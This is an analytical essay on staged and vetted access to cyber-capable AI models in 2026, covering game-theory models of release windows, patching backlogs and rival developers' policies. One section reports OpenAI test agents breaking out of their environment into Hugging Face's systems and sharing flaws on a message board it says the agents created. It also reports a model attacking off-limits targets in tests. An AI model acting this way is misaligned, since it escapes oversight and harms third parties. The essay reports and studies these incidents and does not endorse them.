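### The 24-week window

For a single flaw, the best window had a median of 12 weeks. This might be about right because, on average, an attacker who has made no progress by week 12 and starts again with Mythos Preview will have an exploit around week 19, when the last users are installing the patch. But an attacker who reverse-engineers the patch needs only about 3.4 weeks and would catch roughly two in five users unprotected.

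With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks, or 168 days. Each side still gets only one attempt a week, so the work takes longer. Compared with immediate public release, this window improves defender welfare by 3.48 units and reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. The researchers assume that the developer loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, so its total loss is 1.2 units, well below the defenders' gain.

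Withholding the model from everyone does worse than giving defenders early access because it gives them no advantage over attackers. Defenders also gain little when both sides get a better model. When both the attacker and the defender switched from GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, to Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defender welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Defender welfare was −9.47 when the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6.

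These results support staged access as a policy, but the figure of 168 days is much less reliable than it looks because it depends on success rates that nobody measured. Five AI personas running on GPT-5.1, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, estimated the rates from benchmark results, developers' documents and data on how soon exploits follow patches. To allow for disagreement among the personas, the researchers solved the single-flaw game 150 times for each pair of successive models, drawing new rates each time. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But the draws only reflect differences among the personas, which would probably all share an error in GPT-5.1's judgment, such as overestimating how hard it is to write a patch.

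The game also favours holding back models that hardly anyone thought dangerous. For the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini, an ordinary commercial model from OpenAI, early access was the better choice in 87% of draws, with a median window of 25 weeks, twice as long as the single-flaw window for Mythos Preview. This happens because almost any improvement helps defenders if attackers can't have it, and the game applies the same small penalty for delaying any model. The game can therefore help a developer decide how to release a model it already considers dangerous, but it's a poor way to judge which models are dangerous.

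The weekly figure of 0.05 units assumes that withholding a model for a week causes a loss one-twentieth as large as the damage from a week of attacks on completely unpatched users. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the real loss, so they tried a range of values and picked one for which the choice of window wasn't trivial. A higher value shortens the best window. They also point out that a developer thinking of its own losses may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

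The game has only one developer, so no rival can end the head start by releasing an equivalent model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If it was right, a 24-week head start beginning in April would end before most of those models arrived, but a single competitor releasing one without restrictions during that time would end it early.

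The game also assumes that every defender has the new model from the first week and that no attacker can steal it. In reality, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, and the roughly 50 initial partners were a tiny share of the organisations that needed protection. The game further favours defenders by letting them see exactly how far the attacker has got and choose which flaw to patch accordingly. But it overstates the number of attacks by assuming that attackers care only about doing damage, when real criminals have costs and would attack less.

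The game has no safeguards, so attackers get the model's full abilities as soon as the window closes. But Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, less than 12 weeks after launching Glasswing, with classifiers restricting access to its hacking skills. If the classifiers work, defenders keep their advantage after the public release, and the length of the window matters less. If they fail, the head start lasted less than half of the 24 weeks.

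### Glasswing's patching record

Project Glasswing reached 24 weeks on 22 September 2026. Its public record gives a rough idea of whether defenders could use that much time, at least for the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. Coopersmith (2026) preserved the early figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

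| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 more reports and produced about 23 patches each week. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws. The real figures are probably somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Many of the reports were also recent, so maintainers had much less than 24 weeks to fix those flaws.

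The candidates go through two bottlenecks. Before Anthropic reports most serious flaws, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and writes it up. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this process, and Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because of limited capacity. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the same independent check, so some may be false alarms.

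After that, a maintainer has to find time to fix the flaw. In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had already been patched, which were a small minority. Most of the others had already waited longer or were still waiting. The average therefore doesn't show that the *Oracle's Gambit* game is too pessimistic in assuming that it takes almost seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch.

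Companies that own their code seem to fix flaws much faster than volunteer projects do, as Mozilla did with 271 flaws in Firefox. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning tool Claude Security, customers used it with the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference in speed largely to customers fixing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers. The same head start is therefore worth much more to a large software company than to a small volunteer project, even if both have the same model.

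The partners' own results are much larger and harder to check. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws at partner organisations between April and July. More than 33,000 flaws, including some in open-source software, had been rated serious so far. The partner count came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the real impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard doesn't include the fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products.

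This secrecy has made some security experts suspicious. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust it and described as odd the fact that almost nobody had patched the flaws. Keeping the details of unpatched flaws secret is normal and necessary, but Anthropic could publish how many flaws its partners have fixed without exposing anyone.

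VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) goes further and calls the results "a staggering failure". It compares 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes, a count it took from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. This comparison is unfair because the larger number includes every crash or suspicion that Claude recorded before anyone checked it, and Anthropic's dashboard for the same date shows 629 patches. The more useful comparison is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, which is still a poor rate.

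The number of duplicates jumped from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the jump is not evidence that other people are finding the flaws first, although VulnCheck interprets it that way. VulnCheck's doubts about quality have better support. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer OSS Scanner, which sends findings to volunteers without human review. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

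Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also result in few attacks, because maintainers would have fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group of similar flaws that defenders found without early access.

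A longer head start would do little for a maintainer who can't get through the reports they already have. The game supports this, since the success rates for writing and testing patches had the most influence of the five on attacks and defender welfare. If users installed patches within about two weeks instead of nine, attackers would gain nothing by reverse-engineering them. Funding maintainers and making updates automatic could therefore replace part of the head start, and both would still help after rivals had caught up.

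Defenders can speed up patching only so much. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. In one week that month, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. Early reports suggested that rushed patches were to blame. If so, defenders can't safely skip testing, even though it slows them down.

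Some open-source projects have little time left to fix serious flaws, regardless of who has access to which model. Anthropic has reported these flaws and its 90-day deadline has passed, but it hasn't yet made them public. In November it gave the maintainers 30 more days, and it will start publishing the reports on 1 January 2027.

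## How staged access spread from one developer to the next

AI developers tried staged access long before any model could find zero-days. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse.

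### GPT-2 and its imitators

OpenAI released the four versions of GPT-2 in order of size, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The first had 124 million parameters, and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and studied how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. In May it also published samples from all four versions so that others could train detectors for the largest one before its release. Four university groups studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI.

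The restriction didn't hold for the full nine months. In August, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy wouldn't stop a motivated group from copying the largest version, and it had found little sign of misuse. People on the forums it watched had discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but they didn't seem able to do much with it.

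Some developers adopted similar restrictions. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER, a model that writes fake news, in stages and gave researchers early access. Hugging Face kept some of its internal models private, and AI21 based its public demo on a model no larger than those already published. Salesforce released its model CTRL with an analysis of its social effects. Only GROVER is a clear case of staging. Solaiman and colleagues compiled these examples largely from inside OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that other developers were following its cautious approach.

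In 2022 Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering it as an online service before publishing the parameters. Someone leaked the parameters after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which found that staged releases still had no standard length. Some developers copied GPT-2's staged release, but those that didn't faced no obvious penalty.

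OpenAI had negotiated with each partner separately, which was slow, but it learned a better way to run such a scheme. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then giving them several models on the same terms, an approach some holders of genetic data already used. Trusted-access programmes now work roughly this way. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the report, later moved to Anthropic, so both companies had people who knew the idea well.

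### OpenAI's two-month lead

OpenAI launched its own vetting programme on 5 February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and called its measures precautionary.

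Unvetted users could also use GPT-5.3-Codex, but classifiers passed suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Users who verified their identity faced fewer of these restrictions, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only scheme with more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. It said it wanted defenders to benefit first because many models with hacking skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run or alter.

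Anthropic later justified Glasswing in much the same way. OpenAI's February programme came first, so OpenAI can't have taken the idea of vetting defenders or giving them credits from Glasswing. But far fewer people noticed OpenAI's launch. In April the programmer Simon Willison took OpenAI's next announcement for its answer to Mythos, and admitted he had missed the February one (Willison (2026)). Glasswing made the practice widely known, and rivals and customers had to hear of it before they could come to expect it.

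### Two similar models under different rules

On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI made the announcement that caught Willison's attention. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, added tiers to the company's programme and promised to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledged that this could look like "Anthropic envy" but saw a safer way of releasing dangerous models emerging. Anthropic's launch may have affected the date of the announcement more than its content, since a week is probably too short to train a special version of a model and plan its release, and OpenAI said it was preparing for stronger models due within months.

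Anthropic had just picked its Glasswing partners by hand. OpenAI rejected that approach, without naming any rival. It wanted objective criteria and automated identity checks, and thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI also considered its safeguards good enough for the general release of its current models, and expected them to be good enough for stronger ones.

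OpenAI acted on this view about nine days later by releasing GPT-5.5 to the public with standard safeguards. AISI found that this model matched Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks. On 7 May OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber, saying that conversations with government and business security leaders had informed its approach. The Hacker News (2026) dates GPT-5.5-Cyber's release to June.

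Within a week of the preview, OpenAI had brought its security models, tools and partners together as Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) and Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* both presented it as a competitor to Anthropic's scheme. Like Glasswing, Daybreak had a roster of established security companies, but it used models OpenAI had already announced.

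On 2 June, while still withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Like GPT-5.3-Codex in February, Fable 5 sent risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was also planning a more standardised programme for vetted users of Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that OpenAI already had something similar.

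For nearly seven weeks, then, anyone could use GPT-5.5 while Mythos Preview remained closed to the public. A shared danger point can't fully explain this, because the two models had similar skills. Nor was OpenAI imitating Anthropic. The companies disagreed about how far to trust safeguards, and in June Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's position. (Mythos Preview may have been more dangerous in ways that AISI's tests missed, so some of the difference could still reflect capability.)

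### Google restricts a small model

Google had been a Glasswing partner from the start, so it had seen the programme from inside when it announced its own restricted model on 21 July. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, wrote that only governments and trusted partners would get the model at first, through the CodeMender tool. They gave its dual-use nature as the reason, and wanted frontline defenders to have "a head start", a phrase Anthropic had also used.

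Google's security model was also presented as a cheap alternative to large, expensive ones. In *Google is launching three new AI models, including a security tool*, Tolomia (2026) described it as a rival to Anthropic's offering. Google compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because newer competing models refused to do one of the tests.

Google's decision to limit Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners looks a little surprising given its test results. Google ran each model the same number of times on V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed problems, the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Opus 4.6 found 36. Finding eight more problems than a model already on general sale is a weak reason to restrict access.

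Google had other grounds for caution, though. The Cyber version did much better than the ordinary one at finding serious flaws in complex programs. In another exercise, it found a flaw in one of Google's sensitive systems and wrote a completely reliable exploit that bypassed two standard defences. Google could have decided to restrict it without another developer's example.

Even so, Google is the most likely of the three companies to have imitated another. It was the last to adopt staged access, it had taken part in Glasswing, and it restricted a lightweight model when the public could buy larger ones with safeguards. But by July it could equally have been imitating OpenAI or Anthropic.

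Google turned the pilot into the Fairwind Program on 2 September, starting with governments, critical infrastructure operators and makers of widely used technology. It released the restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on the same day as the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two share a technical foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had released a similar pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June.

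### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, arrived late, largely because of an accident during testing. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits, when the agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees later told a security conference that the agents had created a message board to share the flaws they found.

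Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated.

Astra played no part in the attack, but OpenAI's response delayed Astra's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to isolate its systems better and improve monitoring. The company also delayed some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

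The other cause was Astra's own skill. In August OpenAI warned that the model might reach Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its framework, and on 1 September it confirmed this. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

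In expert-led tests, Astra chained several flaws in a well-protected browser so that opening a single file let an attacker run commands on the computer. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

Both causes arose inside OpenAI. Astra would probably have been late, and its hacking skills restricted, even if Anthropic had never launched Glasswing.

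The incident also changed how OpenAI tested its models. The company set them very hard tasks and placed tempting targets nearby to see whether they would attack those instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, with the same problem in mind. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the model went outside its permitted targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

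### From special versions to whole flagships

Astra went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September. The rollout reached Plus subscribers a day later, though only in OpenAI's tools for coding and longer jobs, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI promised paying users one extra reset of their usage limits for every day they waited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) records that Astra was also available in voice conversations by 9 September.

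The restriction on its hacking skills lasted much longer. At first, only a small group of testers had full use of them, including the US government and some Daybreak companies that OpenAI declined to name. In November, OpenAI was still extending early access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the launch as an echo of Mythos. 9to5Mac compared it to the more recent release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had also given to a limited group first, at the US government's request.

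On 30 September, Google released its own flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, first to vetted defenders in Fairwind, without the usual cyber safeguards, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would be next, but that Google had confirmed no date for a general launch.

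A week later Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its new three-tier programme. It had already widened access in August by letting security companies build Mythos 5 into their products and offering open-source developers $35 million in credits, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports.

| Date in 2026 | Restricted release | First users | When the public got the same or a closely related model |
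|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI: looser safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified users and invited teams | Same day, with safeguards |
| 7 April | Anthropic: Mythos Preview | About 50 partners | After nine weeks (Fable 5) |
| 14 April | OpenAI: GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms and researchers | Already available (GPT-5.4) |
| 7 May | OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Two weeks earlier (GPT-5.5) |
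| 9 June | Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Same day (Fable 5) |
| 21 July | Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Already available (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| 10 August | OpenAI: GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red users | Already available (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 2 September | Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Fairwind partners | Same day (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| 3 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Some Daybreak organisations | From the next day, with safeguards |
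| 30 September | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners | Later, with no date given at launch |
| 5 November | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Two months earlier (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 | Vetted users | Same time (Fable 5.2) |

In nine of the twelve cases, the public already had a closely related model or got one at the same time. Developers mostly restricted a more permissive or more specialised version. Apart from GPT-5.6, only Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon were flagships that a company kept from the public altogether for a while.

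Access to some restricted versions widened after launch. OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer in November, twelve weeks after launch, and planned to do the same with GPT-6 Cyber within weeks. Irregular, the testing firm, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra except on long tasks with many steps, where it did better.

### Developers outside the pattern

These releases come from only three American companies. Microsoft, also a Glasswing partner, had launched a competing security product by July, when *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (McCann, 2026) counted it among Google's rivals. CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* linked the launch to Microsoft's wish to show its independence from OpenAI after the two companies loosened their partnership in April. Competing for the same customers doesn't by itself mean that Microsoft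 adopted Anthropic's release policy.

Meta is harder to classify. According to a September post by Willison (2026), Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3 when Astra came out, and Muse Spark scored higher than Astra on a general index of AI ability. If Muse Spark could hack as well as Astra and Meta had sold it without safeguards to any buyer, that release would be the clearest departure from restricted access so far. But general ability is a poor guide to hacking skill. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the same index, although OpenAI rated only Astra as Critical.

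The same difficulty applies to xAI, the French company Mistral and the main Chinese developers. A company that sells a harmless model to everyone hasn't rejected staged access, because it has no reason to restrict that model. A company has rejected staged access only if it has a model of comparable hacking ability and releases it without restrictions.

The Hugging Face incident shows that at least one Chinese developer had openly released a model that was useful in security work. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused its requests, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. The incident shows that a defender who needed help quickly could get it from a model outside any American company's programme. It doesn't show that the Chinese model was as capable as Mythos, because responding to an attack is less demanding than launching one.

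### The first steps in biology

AI companies also worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but they have mostly handled this risk differently from cybersecurity risk. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it applied the safeguards it already used on other GPT-5 models, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). For cybersecurity, it added the trusted-access programme. A model's risk rating therefore doesn't determine how its developer restricts access.

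Anthropic took a step towards vetted access in biology when it released Fable 5 in June. It planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber restrictions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Access would be tiered, since the public already had the model with its safeguards.

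Staged access is less useful in biology, because developing a vaccine, testing it and giving it to enough people usually takes much longer than patching software. Tiered access may therefore spread to biology without the aim of giving defenders a head start.

### Imitation or a common cause

Two practices spread during 2026. OpenAI was the first that year to give vetted users looser safeguards, and Anthropic was the first to reserve a flagship model for defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Rivals adopted both practices soon enough to meet the timing test. Google announced a restricted model 15 weeks after Glasswing, and both OpenAI and Google held back a flagship within six months of Glasswing.

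The evidence of copying is mixed. Neither OpenAI's April announcement nor Google's July one credits Anthropic, and most of the explicit comparisons came from journalists. Companies seldom credit competitors for their ideas, though, so the omission is weak evidence against copying. The details of the programmes are more informative, and they suggest influence in both directions. Anthropic adopted a fallback to a weaker model four months after OpenAI did, and introduced separate tiers six months after OpenAI did. Google's description of its head start resembled Anthropic's earlier one, and Google also released public and restricted versions together, as Anthropic had. Each of these choices also has an obvious practical purpose, so copying is hard to prove.

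Partners that got early access from one developer could have come to expect it from the others. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing, and by August OpenAI was letting them build its models into their security products. Such an expectation would be a market precedent even if no executive at OpenAI or Google set out to imitate Anthropic.

Vetting for the most permissive models has lasted longer than withholding models from the public. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market for nearly seven weeks after the public could use GPT-5.5, so its restriction lasted for a time despite competition. OpenAI gave up little by keeping Astra from ordinary subscribers for about a day, but it gave up more by delaying the launch for weeks. All three companies still required vetting in November, though it costs them less than withholding a model because they can sell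 the ordinary versions to everyone else.

A common cause explains most of what OpenAI did. The company had a risk framework and a vetting programme before Glasswing, and its own accident slowed Astra. Imitation more plausibly explains Google's actions and Anthropic's later move towards tiers. Reserving a whole flagship model for defenders is the practice most closely associated with Anthropic, but OpenAI had already done it once under official pressure. OpenAI and Google may have done it again in September as much in response to Washington as to Anthropic.

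## Why a developer matches a rival's restrictions or undercuts them

When a developer withholds a dangerous model, its rivals can sell something similar to everyone it turned away. OpenAI did this in April, when it released GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI was withholding a flagship model of its own. A simple game-theory model helps explain why the same company might undercut a rival at one time and match its restrictions at another.

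### A game with two developers

In this game, whose scores are invented for illustration, two developers have equally dangerous models, and each must either restrict its model or release it. If both restrict, attackers get little help and neither company loses customers to the other, so each scores 3. If both release, they still share the market but attacks increase, so each scores 2. If only one releases, it takes customers from the other and scores 4, while the other scores 1.

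| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restricts, A gets 3 by restricting too and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by restricting and 2 by releasing. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restricted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

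Releasing is better by exactly 1 in either case, so the choice reverses if releasing brings an extra loss above 1, or if restricting brings an extra gain above 1 that only the restricting company receives. The loss and gain add up, so 0.6 of each would also be enough. The game changes more if either depends on what the rival does.

| Change to the game | A's better choice if B restricts | A's better choice if B releases |
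|---|---|---|
| None | Release (4 against 3) | Release (2 against 1) |
| Releasing always costs 1.5 | Restrict (3 against 2.5) | Restrict (1 against 0.5) |
| Restricting always earns 1.5 | Restrict (4.5 against 4) | Restrict (2.5 against 2) |
| Releasing costs 2, but only if the rival restricts | Restrict (3 against 2) | Release (2 against 1) |
| Restricting earns 2, but only if the rival releases | Release (4 against 3) | Restrict (3 against 2) |

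When releasing always carries a penalty of 1.5, A restricts regardless of what B does. Restrictions would then spread through a common cause, not through precedent. As models became more dangerous, the penalty from releasing them would pass the threshold for each company separately.

If releasing a model hurts a developer only when its rival restricts, the developer will copy its rival. The industry could then settle into either restricting or releasing, and whoever moves first may decide which, so a precedent has the most influence in this case. The harm might be blame. After an attack, a company will struggle to defend having sold a model that its rival considered too dangerous to sell, but it would have an excuse if everybody had sold one.

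If restricting access benefits a developer only when its rival releases, the developer does the opposite of its rival. A reputation for caution might create this incentive, because it helps a company most when no other company is cautious.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, since they release new models every few months. Suppose each restricts until the other releases, and then releases in every later round. The first company to release gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Mutual restriction can then last if each company values the next round at least half as much as the current one. But each has to be able to tell whether the other is really restricting its model, which is hard when the restriction consists of classifiers that outsiders can't inspect.

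Landolt and colleagues modeled a game with a single developer and left competition between developers to future work. The companies' prices, partnerships and public statements give a rough idea of which gains and losses could be large enough to affect whether a developer matches a rival's restrictions or undercuts them.

### What a developer gains by restricting

Vetted customers pay Anthropic nothing extra for looser safeguards. Yellow's *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens* reports that in June Anthropic set the same input price, $10 per million tokens, for the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. In November Anthropic cut the price of the latest Mythos model to $8 for input and $40 for output, and CloudZero notes that the public version has the same price list. The earlier Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, according to LLM Stats, a site that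 compares models. That premium probably had more to do with the cost of running Mythos Preview, which was larger than any previous Claude model, than with its exclusivity.

Competition would make a premium hard to keep anyway. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the industry, puts Astra's price at roughly $10 and $50, so by November Anthropic's restricted model was cheaper than OpenAI's public one. OpenAI has also discounted restricted access. In September it offered every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, though it charged the standard price for Daybreak Red.

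Scarce computing capacity is a more convincing reason. Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, argues in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that Anthropic's real cost was opportunity cost. A chip that runs Mythos Preview for one customer can't serve another at the same time, and Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing models. Subscribers would have made the shortage much worse because they pay a flat fee. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 of Claude usage at list prices, or $14,000 of usage of OpenAI's Codex. By limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, Anthropic could reserve capacity for customers able to pay for what they used.

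After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI told investors that it had been adding computing capacity faster than Anthropic. In a memo to staff that month, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, but if it was right, Anthropic gave up less by restricting its model than OpenAI would have. In the game, that would put one company above the threshold and the other below it, so they would behave differently even with equally dangerous models, as they did in April and May.

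Restriction also makes a model harder to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for an account to pass as an ordinary customer. Collection on that scale would be much harder to hide among some 50 vetted partners. Stratechery points out that slowing copies protects the developer's prices, whether or not it improves safety.

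The relationships a developer forms through these programmes may be worth more to it than the fees. OpenAI lists US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among its partners. By September its partners were announcing more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Security vendors bring the models to customers who would never apply to Daybreak themselves, and a vendor that has built a product around one model has some reason to stay with it. That doesn't make the relationship exclusive, as several large vendors work with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

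Partners also tell developers what is wrong with their models. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some told OpenAI that earlier GPT models had refused legitimate security questions, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber partly to fix this. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that older models had left unresolved for weeks. Open-source maintainers give even more direct feedback by accepting or rejecting patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports that its open-source project has produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. A developer can't get this feedback from its own benchmarks, though it could get much of it by hiring testers.

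Caution can also help a company hire. Stratechery argues that researchers want to work for a company that takes the dangers seriously, that OpenAI has lost a lot of talent to Anthropic, and that Anthropic's safety policies also tend to be good for its business. This advantage depends partly on rivals looking less careful, so it would shrink if every developer restricted its models.

Protection from blame may be the largest gain from restricting a model, though it is the hardest to quantify. If criminals used a public model to shut down a hospital network, its developer would face lawsuits and angry officials. Judging by its lobbying, OpenAI seems to take this risk seriously. Platformer reports that the company backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. A record of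 withholding dangerous models would presumably help a company show it hadn't been reckless. This protection also becomes more valuable as models become more capable, whereas most of the other gains would be about the same for a harmless product.

### What restriction costs

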